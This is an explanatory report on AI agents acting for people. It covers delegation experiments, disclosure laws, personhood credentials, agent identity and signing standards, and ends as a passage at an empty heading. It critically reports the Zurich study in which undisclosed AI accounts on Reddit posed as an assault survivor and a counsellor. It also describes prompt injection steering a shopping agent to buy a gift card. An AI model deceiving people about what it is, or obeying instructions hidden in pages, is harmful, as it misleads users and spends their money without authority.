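Of the 12 groups whose members played for themselves, 8 reached the target. In other groups, all six players handed the whole game to simple programs. When players each picked one of five ready-made programs, 13 of 15 groups succeeded, and when they set up their own, 7 of 8 did. Overall, 87% of groups succeeded with delegation and 67% without it, but with so few groups, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

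The programs people chose are further evidence that delegation helped. The researchers' model of ordinary human play underestimated how often players would pick the program that always gave 4 units and overestimated how often they would pick the one that gave nothing. Only 8% of those who set up their own program made it give nothing throughout.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the program works as a commitment device, which holds people to a plan. A person who sees others give little in round three may feel betrayed and stop giving, but someone who has delegated can't change course. The machine may not be essential, since they cite an experiment by de Melo in which people acted more fairly through a programmed agent, but did the same when they had to write down all their decisions in advance. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues,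 2026) describes a further experiment in which people could revise their programs. They still aimed for the target, and a bad first round affected them less than it affected people playing directly. So planning ahead may help even when people can change their minds.

The benefit did not extend to people who played alongside the programs. Groups of three people and three programs taken from successful groups reached the target in 11 of 16 games, about as often as groups of people alone. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people thought humans had contributed more than the programs, although the programs had given very slightly more. Earnings were more unequal in every version with programs, and most people who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

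### When the other side knows that a machine decided

Delegating can also change how others treat the person who delegates. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five two-player games in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the players. That player still received the winnings, so treating ChatGPT badly cost a person money.

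| Choice | When a person decided for the other side | When ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most popular option when both had to match | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer when dividing 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The machine penalty therefore appeared even though a human would get the money. Telling people whom an agent represents may reduce the penalty, as the experiments on who receives a machine's winnings suggest, but doesn't remove it. The measured gaps may be somewhat too large, because each participant made one choice with a human partner and another with ChatGPT, which encourages people to treat the two differently.

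Some of the distrust was justified, because ChatGPT often returned little of the money it received in the trust game. But it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where people withheld cooperation from a partner more dependable than most humans.

In another version, participants knew that the other player might have delegated but not whether they had. Participants made much the same choices as they did with a known human, and trust and cooperation did not fall, even though participants expected others to delegate. Players delegated 41% of their decisions, and slightly fewer (38%) when the other side would find out. People who delegate therefore have a reason to hide it, since their partners treat them worse only when they know about the delegation.

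### Why delegation helps in one task and harms in another

Delegation removes the moment at which a person has to act. In the shared-goal game, that is when people get nervous about the other players and hold back, so delegating could make them more cooperative. In the die-roll task, it is when their conscience stops them from falsely typing a six, so delegating could make the same people less honest.

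The tasks also have different incentives. Someone who cheats on the die roll gains money at no risk, and no other participant loses anything. In the shared-goal game, a player who gives too little may lose everything along with the rest of the group, so even a fairly selfish player has reason to choose a generous program.

The instructions also differed. Players in the shared-goal game had to choose exactly how much their program would give, so a free-rider had to pick a program that gave nothing. That is closer to writing explicit rules than to turning a dial. If players could have set a dial between "reach the target" and "maximize my earnings", more of them might have left the free-riding to the machine. Running that version of the game would show how much of the good result depended on explicit choices.

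Requests to real agents are often closer to the dial. Someone who would feel bad about booking tables at three restaurants and cancelling two may happily tell an agent to make sure they get a table on Saturday. An agent that shows its plan and asks for approval would bring back some of that discomfort, though the experiment with explicit rules suggests it wouldn't bring back all of it.

Whether others can see the delegation also matters, because they may react to it. The die-roll task had no other player. In the shared-goal game, every player in a delegating group used a program, so nobody could single out one person for doing so. Dvorak and colleagues' participants faced one partner at a time and could respond directly to that partner's use of a machine. Delegation could therefore improve what a principal asks for and still make the other side less cooperative.

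### Which findings have held up

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, review research on groups that include both people and AI agents. They accept the result from the colouring game and cite a 2024 paper, which Christakis also co-wrote, in which simple agents helped groups make creative discoveries. They expect a few well-placed agents to help, but expect trust and performance to fall when people become the minority. They warn that most of the evidence comes from small, short studies, and treat their own recommendations as hypotheses to test.

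The review doesn't discuss the robot experiment, and it offers less support on delegation than it seems to. Its statement that acting through an AI can make people less honest rests on Han and colleagues, who rely mainly on experiments by Köbis and colleagues. Those experiments are better support. The rates in the die-roll task were almost the same in two separate samples of 597 and 801 people, even though delegation was compulsory in one and optional in the other.

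## Labelling machines and proving that someone is a person

People who delegate to a machine get better treatment when they hide it, so few are likely to disclose it. Some laws therefore require machines to identify themselves. A website can also ask its users to prove that they are people. Unlike labelling, this doesn't depend on operators being honest, but it puts the burden on people, who didn't cause the problem.

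### Disclosure laws in California and the EU

California's bot law took effect on 1 July 2019, according to Steptoe's *No Bots About It*. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the message's content to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law therefore covers a bot that poses as a happy customer to sell a mattress, but not one that poses as a person to argue about religion or keep somebody company.

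The duty falls on whoever uses the bot, not on web hosts or internet providers. The law firm Proskauer points out that the law gives victims no right to sue. State officials can enforce it under California's unfair competition law, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Epiq's *California Online Bot Law*. Two legislators proposed amending the bot law in *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), but a committee shelved the bill that August.

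Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is much broader, and it applies even when no one meant to deceive. It divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system and release it under their own name, and deployers, who use one for anything other than private purposes. A provider is usually the developer and a deployer is usually the operator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four duties.

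| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of AI that interacts with people | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, from the first contact at the latest | It is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| Providers of AI that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Help with standard editing, or changes that aren't substantial |
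| Deployers of AI that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to it | None beyond police work |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes, or AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Text that a person has reviewed and a publisher takes responsibility for; special rules for art and satire |

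All four duties also have exceptions for systems that the law authorises for detecting crime.

All four are in force as of December 2026. They began to apply on 2 August, but a July amendment gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The same amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and later, which may be why some companies thought the transparency rules had been postponed too. Breaking the transparency rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

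Under the guidelines, an AI agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't tell whether an agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. Exchanges between machines are exempt if their output isn't meant to reach a person, so a shopping agent that deals only with a shop's software doesn't have to disclose anything under this rule.

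The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose that an agent is a machine. Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and the guidelines are not binding, so a court could decide that naming the principal is optional. The European Commission approved the text of the guidelines in July but said they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

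Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough disclosure, with reminders where people may be vulnerable or may grow attached to the system. Calling the system an "assistant" or adding a line to the terms and conditions isn't enough. Having an employee who could step in doesn't remove a company's duty to disclose, but a reply that an employee has properly reviewed and sent counts as the employee's own.

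### What a machine loses by identifying itself

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, measured how much cooperation is lost when people are told that their partner is a machine. They recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half played with another person and half with S++, a program that learns during the game. It rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. They told some participants in each half the truth about their partner and misled the others, to separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label.

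Leaving the labels aside, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% of rounds with other people. The gap grew during the game because cooperation between people declined while cooperation with bots stayed steady. But people cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed that their partner was a bot. Bots therefore got more cooperation than real people did when they passed for people, but less when they were identified as bots. Identified bots caught up only late in the game, when cooperation between people had fallen.

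The label made no clear difference in the first round. The gap appeared in the second, after people had seen their partner's opening move, whether that move was generous or selfish. People may have started out fairly open-minded and then given a supposed bot less credit for the same behaviour. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better when they treat the bot like a human, but they cooperated no more than participants who hadn't received this advice.

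The penalty for disclosure probably varies. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues collected their data in the winter of 2017–18 with a program that couldn't talk. In the newer experiments with language models, some openly labelled agents met no penalty while others still did, so a well-behaved agent that can talk may lose little or nothing by disclosing what it is.

### Consent and efficiency

Where disclosure reduces cooperation, it can hurt the person as well as the bot. Participants who cooperated more with the bots tended to earn more, so a rule meant to protect people may leave them with less money than if they hadn't known they were dealing with a bot. A bot can't avoid this by asking for permission to pass as human, because asking reveals that it is a bot.

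Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree in advance to a general policy of letting machines deceive them in some situations. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so that the jury can't favour men. They acknowledge that the comparison is weak because the screen makes hiring fairer as well as better, whereas nobody owes fairness to a machine. The cases also differ because the jury knows about the screen and what it hides, while someone who takes a bot for a person has a false belief.

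A notice that the partner may be either a person or a machine would match the screen more closely. In the experiments on delegation to ChatGPT, participants who knew only that the other side might have delegated behaved much as they did when they knew it was a human. So such a notice might keep most of the cooperation without lying to anyone. But European companies probably can't use it, because the Commission's guidelines reject general statements such as "Services on this website use AI".

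The main reply to the efficiency argument is that a person's consent matters more than a better result. People may have reasons to avoid a machine that are unrelated to points in a game, such as not wanting to confide in one or wanting their words to reach a person. Responding in Nature Middle East (2019) to the experiment, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hoped for a right to know when one is dealing with a machine in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues agree that the choice belongs to the people affected. The open disagreement is whether people can make that choice collectively and in advance, or whether each person has to know each time.

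### The undisclosed commenters on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich obtained neither kind of consent. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI to run accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Members post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's abstract, reports that the accounts replied to 1,061 posts. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The accounts typically waited about 15 minutes before replying so that they didn't look too fast. For some of the posts, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

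Replies that used these guesses earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies written without them, 9% for replies from a model trained on past winning comments, and 3% for human comments. The team therefore reported that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

That comparison overstates the AI's advantage. The human figure averages every direct reply, including hasty ones, while each AI comment had been chosen over 15 others. Measured against individual users, the personalised replies matched roughly the top 1%, which is impressive but not six times better than a good human debater. The team also excluded more than half of the posts because they were later deleted, leaving 478. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or about 8%. This rate is probably lower because it counts every comment instead of one per post. The profiles, the most intrusive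 part of the study, had no detectable effect on persuasion.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. They said their rules ban undisclosed AI comments and they would have refused permission. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that the bots had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to iAfrica, the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Reddit made formal legal demands against the researchers. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by the approval but gave the lead researcher a warning.

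People could condemn the study without showing that the bots' arguments were bad, and some of those arguments may have been very good. A survivor's account of an assault is evidence only if the assault happened, so readers who changed their minds because of a bot's invented account had relied on something false. California's disclosure law would probably not have helped those readers, because the bots weren't selling anything or trying to influence an election.

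### How well automatic detection works

The Zurich researchers report that no user suggested that AI had written the comments, and the accounts earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. This raises the question of whether software can detect a careful bot when readers can't.

Software can try to identify AI-run accounts by what they write or how they behave. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) explains why both methods were already weakening. Classifiers that guess whether AI wrote a text make mistakes. Watermarks, hidden patterns that a developer builds into a model's output, are unreliable in short texts, and anyone who runs an open model can remove the code that adds them. Neither classifiers nor watermarks can detect bots that only like and repost what real people have written. Behavioural checks were weakening because AI could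 already solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, and bots were learning to move the mouse and scroll as people do.

Models have become far more capable since then. The EU's marking duty should make it easier to recognise output from companies that obey it, but it won't help with text from an operator who strips the marks out. In 2026, detection can catch careless automation and raise suspicion about the rest, but it can't prove that a particular account is a machine. An overall accuracy figure would mean little, because platforms can't count the bots they miss. Adler and colleagues noted that there was no standard way to measure how many accounts AI runs.

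Even a detector that seems accurate can wrongly flag many people. Suppose bots run 100 of a forum's 10,000 accounts, and a detector catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. It will flag 95 bots and 99 people, so more than half of the accounts it flags belong to people. Some of these people may have good reasons for seeming artificial. Adler and colleagues give the example of a man who has lost his speech and uses an AI copy of his own voice, which phone systems mistake for a scammer's.

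Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* (2026) describes a policy under which permitted bots carry a label. If an account behaves suspiciously, for example by posting very fast, Reddit requests verification that a person is behind it rather than assuming it is a bot. The company expects such requests to be rare.

### How a personhood credential works

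A personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person, lets someone answer that request without giving a name. It relies on two things that Adler and colleagues argue AI can't do: pass for a person offline and break modern cryptography. It works in five steps.

1. A person enrols with an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and hasn't already received a credential from it. It can rely on identity documents, on a biometric such as an iris scan, or on people who already have credentials and can vouch for the applicant.
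2. The person's device creates a pair of matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones and never sees the private key.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is "I hold a private key that matches some public key on this list". The site doesn't learn which one.
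4. The device also computes a pseudonym for that site, called a nullifier. In simplified form, it is N = H(k, s), where k is the private key, s is the site's name and H is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The same person always gets the same N on the same site but a different N on every other site.
5. The site stores N and counts how many accounts it has opened. It can allow one account, or three, and refuse the next. If it bans someone, it can block N, and that person can't return with the same credential.

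The pseudonym makes the system private. Two websites that compare records can't tell from the credential that they share a user, even with the issuer's help. They may still find out in other ways, such as by comparing browsers or email addresses. Credentials expire or require the holder to verify again periodically, so that a stolen one doesn't work forever.

Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but a person can get credentials from several issuers. If a site accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open three accounts. That person could do much less damage with three false accounts than with three thousand. Adler and colleagues prefer having several issuers to having a single one, which would have power over everyone.

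### Systems in use in 2026

Few of the systems that websites use in 2026 meet every part of this definition. Biometric Update lists three that Reddit is considering or already using. The lightest is a passkey, a login stored on a device that its owner unlocks with something such as a fingerprint. Reddit admits that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something", and the system doesn't stop one person from having many passkeys.

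World ID comes closer, using an iris scan to check that someone hasn't enrolled before. Reddit praises it for keeping identity separate from account information and usage data. The network behind it reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Several governments have investigated or restricted its collection of biometric data, though some later lifted their bans. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also co-founded the company that developed World ID, and two of the paper's lead authors worked at OpenAI. Adler and colleagues disclose the connection and say they endorse no particular system.

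Reddit's last resort is a government ID check by an outside company, used in countries that require it, such as the UK and Australia. Reddit calls this the least secure and least private of its options. But an issuer can check a government document once and then give out an anonymous credential, so that the holder doesn't have to reveal their name to every website. British Columbia's government already issues something similar.

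### Lending, issuers' power and exclusion

A personhood credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that a person is typing. Someone can verify an account on a dating site and then let an agent write all the messages, and the credential will remain valid. Adler and colleagues also expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts for money and hand them over to bots, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent each.

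Account limits make this more expensive. A worker can solve CAPTCHAs all day but can verify only one or a few accounts per site, and loses access to that site if the buyer misuses them. The limits therefore make it much harder for one person to run a thousand fake accounts, but do almost nothing to stop a thousand people from running one agent each. That is enough for some institutions, such as an online poll, which mainly needs each person to vote only once and where it may not matter if an agent fills in the form. A forum that wants human conversation still has to watch for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours. A site that welcomes agents may want people to lend their credentials openly, to show that a real person is behind the agent, although only an agent credential could show who that person is.

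Issuers gain power because they decide who counts as a person online. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create fake people for its own use. Websites also gain power because they can impose bans that users can't evade. Such bans are useful against persistent troublemakers but harsh on people who broke a rule by accident. Audits and competing issuers would limit these risks, but a cheat could get another credential from each extra issuer that a site accepts.

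Credential requirements could most harm the people least able to prove who they are. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and older people may find frequent checks difficult. Anyone can lose the phone that holds their credential. An issuer that protects privacy by keeping no record of which credential belongs to whom can't easily cancel and replace a lost one. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the damage but must be renewed more often.

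Websites could exclude fewer people by requiring credentials only for extra features and leaving the basic service open to all. Even then, readers who get used to seeing verified accounts may start to ignore or distrust people without them.

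## Credentials that show who runs an agent and what it may do

A personhood credential shows that a real person is behind an account, which is of limited use to a shop that is willing to sell to agents. When an agent tries to buy running shoes, the shop may want to know which agent it is, who runs it and what its principal allowed it to do.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A well-known company's agent can spend more than its user permitted, and a user can give valid permission to an agent nobody has heard of. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to grant it. A service can also check that an agent has authority without learning who gave it, much as a cinema can check a ticket without learning who bought it.

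### Identifying the agent and the people behind it

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, which show whether an AI agent is taking part in an interaction and, if so, which one. Developers can watermark the text and images a model produces, but not actions such as booking a hotel, so an identifier would accompany everything the agent does, including its requests to outside services.

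The word "agent" can refer to a product or to one running copy of it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the copy an instance, meaning the model and supporting software as set up for one user, with its own history and tools. Two people may use the same assistant, one to compare prices and the other to send scam messages. A site that can identify only the product has to accept both or refuse both.

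The 2025 paper divides the job into identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Identity binding means confirming the identity of a person or company that the law recognises, then linking it to the agent or its actions. Certification covers claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or what data it collects. Others can verify these claims, and the certifier can withdraw them. An agent ID holds all this information for one instance of an agent.

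Binding an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name. Chan and colleagues compare it to a car's number plate, which other drivers can see but can link to a name only through a registry. They also point out that the identity could belong to someone other than the user, such as a manager who reviews the agent's work or an insurer that has taken on some of the risk, so a site has to check whose identity it is getting.

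An agent can also start other agents to do part of a job. In 2024, Chan and colleagues warned that there was no way to tell when an agent had done this. If the new agent has no identifier of its own, a shop may receive a request from an unknown program even though the agent that started it is registered.

### Writing down what the agent may do

Many people give an agent access to an account by letting it use their login. The site then treats the agent as a customer with full powers, and any limits exist only in the instructions the user typed to the agent. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to show the site those limits. They built on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", which already let someone give an app access to a calendar without handing over a password.

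One design uses three digital tokens. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The third, the delegation token, links the two and lists what the agent may do for that user and under what conditions. A service can check the tokens before acting, and the user can withdraw the delegation later.

Ordinary language can be hard to turn into rules that software can enforce. An instruction like "don't buy anything I'd regret" is harder to convert than "spend no more than $100." South and colleagues suggest translating a user's wording into explicit access rules that people can inspect, but the user still has to notice any mistakes in the translation.

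### A purchase from permission to receipt

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one pair of running shoes for no more than $100 by Friday. The user approves a delegation with those limits, and the service that manages the user's login signs it. The signature is evidence that someone with access to the user's account approved the limits. It can't show whether the user read them or meant the $100 to include delivery.

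The agent then visits a shop and signs its request. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for doing this, relies on a pair of matching keys like the ones in a personhood credential. The developer or operator keeps the private key and publishes the public one. A User-Agent header is easy to fake, but only someone with the private key can produce a signature that matches the public key. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, give an example of a signed request, which has these parts:

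| Part of the request | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The site's name and the page's path | Ties the signature to one page, so that nobody can reuse it on another |
| Creation and expiry times | Limit how long the signature works, to one hour in the example |
| Key identifier | Shows which public key to check the signature against |
| Nonce, a value that the agent uses only once | Exposes a copy of an earlier request |
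| Tag | Shows which protocol the agent is using and, in the payment networks' versions, whether it is browsing or paying |

In the arrangement that Lohe and Allen describe, Cloudflare checks all this for the shop before the request arrives. It looks up the public key, confirms that the time is within the permitted window, rejects a nonce it has recently seen and checks the tag. It then reassembles the exact text that the agent should have signed and tests the signature against the key.

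If the request passes, the shop knows that it came from someone who holds the private key, but not who that is. Jonathan Hoyland warned at a November 2025 meeting on Web Bot Auth that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own web address (IETF minutes, 2025). A dishonest company could list a respected operator's key as its own and take credit for that operator's good behaviour. The shop therefore depends on whoever maintains the list to link each key to the right name.

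The signature also covers only what the agent chose to sign, as TinyFish, a company's technical publication, explains. In Lohe and Allen's example, the agent is only browsing and signs just the site's name and the path. If it signed only these at the checkout, the signature wouldn't show whether it had ordered one pair of shoes or ten.

A payment network can supply the missing name. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both require agents to register, and each network keeps a directory of their public keys. The network can also link the agent to a cardholder, so the shop can recognise a returning customer. The shop can tell the agent how to pay, for example with a network token, which stands in for the card number. Lohe and Allen planned a setting that would let a shop automatically admit every agent registered with either network, even if the shop blocks most other bots.

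Companies often call these checks "Know Your Agent", after the know-your-customer rules that require banks to confirm their clients' identities. The term has no agreed definition. One provider might confirm only that a registered company built the agent, while another might also confirm which customer the agent is working for.

Registration doesn't show that the agent is following its instructions. Lohe and Allen say a merchant may need to know a shopper's particular instructions, but none of the features they describe passes those instructions on. The shop could learn that a registered agent is acting for a real cardholder, but it wouldn't know about the $100 limit unless it also received the delegation.

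Finally, the parties keep a record. If the agent buys shoes for $140, an investigator can compare the order with the spending limit in the signed delegation. A limit of $100 would point to a fault in the agent, while a limit of $150 would suggest that the user had forgotten what they approved. Without a signed delegation, the investigator would have to rely on the user's and the operator's accounts. The record won't explain why the agent overspent, and it may be split between different parties. Chan and colleagues note that an outside service sees only the activity that concerns it, so the shop has the order, while the operator has the record of the other 29 shops the agent visited.

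### One abuser behind a shared agent

All of this is easier when each agent has its own connection to the shop. But many personal agents share their operator's servers, so the shop can't tell one user from thousands of others. Cloudflare published a position paper on the problem on 5 November 2026. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) reports that the paper's author, Bryan Becker, lists 14 difficulties that agents create for sites, including disputed purchases and articles read without anyone seeing an ad.

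A video service can block VPNs, which hide a visitor's address, and ask customers to switch theirs off. Becker argues that blocking intermediaries stops working once most traffic comes through agents, because the site would be turning away most of its customers. The paper gives no date for when that might happen, and agents that act for a user still make up a tiny share of web requests.

Under Becker's proposed Intermediation Principle, an intermediary between a user and a site should change neither their business relationship nor anyone's responsibility for security. A shop that can recognise a loyal customer or ban a dishonest one in person should be able to do the same when that customer sends an agent. The shop should also be able to hold the agent and its operator to account, because an agent can do things no user can. The paper adds a four-level scale of user identity, presumably because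 a site needs to know less about someone reading an article than about someone buying on credit.

The principle is fairly persuasive as a defence of sites, which would otherwise lose protections they already had. It is less clear that sites should get back everything they knew about visitors. Some people use an intermediary so that the site knows less about them, and a rule that restores the old relationship would also bring back the tracking.

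One tool Becker describes is a hashed user ID, which Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* explains is a scrambled identifier for a customer's account, computed separately for each zone (usually a single website). Suppose 5,000 people use the same shopping assistant, and one of them keeps ordering shoes from a shop and falsely claiming that they never arrived. If the shop blocks the assistant's addresses, it loses the other 4,999 customers. With the hashed ID, it can write a rule against that one account.

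A shop could always close an account on its own system, but the hashed ID also lets the filter in front of the shop act on that account and connect it with traffic patterns, without using the customer's plain username. The ID doesn't help with visitors who never log in. An abuser who opens a new account will presumably get a new ID, so the tool works best where opening accounts is difficult. Requiring a personhood credential could make it difficult. Cloudflare offered the feature in early access to large customers already using its bot-management product.

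### The state of the standards

Companies have been building on Web Bot Auth faster than it has been standardized. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for it in October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, the group was supposed to submit its specifications for authentication by 30 April 2026 and its guidance for operators by 31 August.

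The work met objections from the start. Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted the group to define the problem first, according to the November 2025 minutes. Campbell suggested an existing method, in which both ends of a connection present certificates, as a solution that would take less work. By July 2026 Rescorla had co-written a rival proposal that keeps senders anonymous, and the agenda published by the IETF (2026) allotted it 40 minutes, the same as the signature draft.

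Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare had built on a format for signing bots' web messages that could still change. When TinyFish described it, the format was an individual draft dated June 2026 that the working group had not adopted, although the general method for signing web messages was already an approved standard.

By the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, discussion had spread well beyond signatures. Flanagan describes a joint session of the working groups on OAuth and on identifying software that runs across several systems. Participants discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish a piece of software from a particular copy of it, which matters when an agent starts a helper. Another session explored how to trace delegation from one party to the next. Flanagan expects deciding when to use these mechanisms and what information to send through them will be at least as hard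 as designing them.

Becker's paper also announced a coalition to take Cloudflare's ideas to standards bodies, though Rijo notes that it didn't name the members.

### Agents that sign nothing

An agent that runs in the user's own browser can send unsigned requests from the user's IP address and under the user's login. Cloudflare's paper mostly concerns agents hosted elsewhere and treats local ones, such as OpenClaw, separately. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting in court partly over whether an agent in the user's browser has to identify itself.

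Supporters of credentials can reply that good agents will sign if signing gets them better service. A site that recognises an agent can give it information in a more convenient format, and shops can let registered agents past their bot filters. So far the incentive is weak, because websites often refuse bots that are working for a user, and an operator who expects to be refused has good reason to leave the agent unidentified.

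The gap matters less when the user has logged in. If a local agent orders ten pairs of shoes from someone's account, the shop knows whose account it was and can cancel the order or close the account. The gap matters more for activity that needs no account, such as copying articles, because the site has nobody to hold responsible.

### Who keeps the list

A shop that admits only listed agents gives power to whoever keeps the list. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, operators must apply and comply with the company's policy to join its list of signed agents. Agent Community, a site critical of this arrangement, adds that applicants must reach a minimum volume of traffic and that Cloudflare removes inactive agents. It calls the system quality control for paying customers but gatekeeping for the wider web. A student's agent built for a dozen friends could sign every request correctly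 and still have too little traffic to qualify.

The signatures don't depend on any one list, because anyone can publish a key and any site can check it. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard way for operators to publish details about their agents and for sites to find them. That would make it easier to set up competing lists, but most shop owners will probably keep their provider's default setting. Cloudflare's own staff seem to see the danger, as Galilee and colleagues describe a possible future in which "a handful of stacks own discovery, identity, and payments" and everyone else has to go through them.

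### From identifying agents to tracking people

A person's agents may reveal more about them than their browsing does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who wants a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline might once have seen only a website visit. If the agent passes along its instructions to prove its authority, the airline could learn about the medical condition and the interview. If the same identifier also appears at a pharmacy and a recruitment site, somebody could piece together much of the person's life.

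*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. A site could distinguish wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how many requests agents make, without tying any request to a specific sender. Identifiers that differ from site to site, like Cloudflare's hashed ID, also make it harder for sites to compare records.

The person running an agent can stay anonymous to a newspaper that only wants to stop the agent from downloading its whole archive, but a shop that sells a $900 bicycle on credit needs the person's name, or at least a way to get it if the payment fails. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's identity. This keeps it from the shop, but the intermediary may then be able to see everywhere the person's agents go.

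### Valid signatures on bad requests

A signature can't show that an agent has good intentions, because a scammer can register a company and sign every request. Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents, nevertheless said that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity systems will show a site owner who is making a request but not whether to allow it.

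An honest operator's agent can also go wrong through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Cloudflare Agents Week*, by flyingpenguin, quotes Cloudflare listing this among the risks of current agents. If a hidden instruction makes the shopping agent order a gift card, the order will still carry a valid signature from a registered agent.

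Identity still has some value here because it lets others build a record of past behaviour. A passport lets a border officer recognise someone who caused trouble before, even though it doesn't reveal what the traveller plans to do. An operator whose agents repeatedly place bad orders can lose its registration, although this works only if the operator can't easily register again.

### Limits that work on strangers

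A site can also apply the same limits to everyone. A restaurant can take a deposit for each seat, and a shop can limit sales to two pairs of shoes per delivery address. If the user's bank issues a single-use payment token capped at $100, a hijacked agent can't use it to spend $140, even at a shop that doesn't support delegation tokens.

Charging for access works the same way. Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August 2026, made identity optional, and extended paid access from crawlers to any caller. A publisher that receives a fair price for each article may not care which agent is reading.

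These limits have an advantage while standards are unsettled. Chan and colleagues observe that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas tools for supervising an agent or undoing its actions help even if few people adopt them. For example, a shop that holds every large order for an hour so the customer can cancel protects its customers from a faulty agent, whether or not the agent has a credential.

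Caps work best on harms that come in quantities, such as money spent, restaurant tables held or pages copied. A single defamatory post or stolen medical record does harm even if the agent stays well under any sensible cap, and a refund won't undo it. A site therefore has a much stronger reason to ask who is responsible for an agent before allowing actions like these.

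## Whether a website may turn agents away

A website can refuse to deal with AI agents, but an agent that runs in a customer's browser without identifying itself may get in anyway. Amazon asked US courts to keep one such agent, made by the AI company Perplexity, out of its store, and so far it has lost. Websites can still block agents and set terms for their customers, but they will find it much harder to use anti-hacking law against a company whose agent runs on the customer's own computer.

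### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

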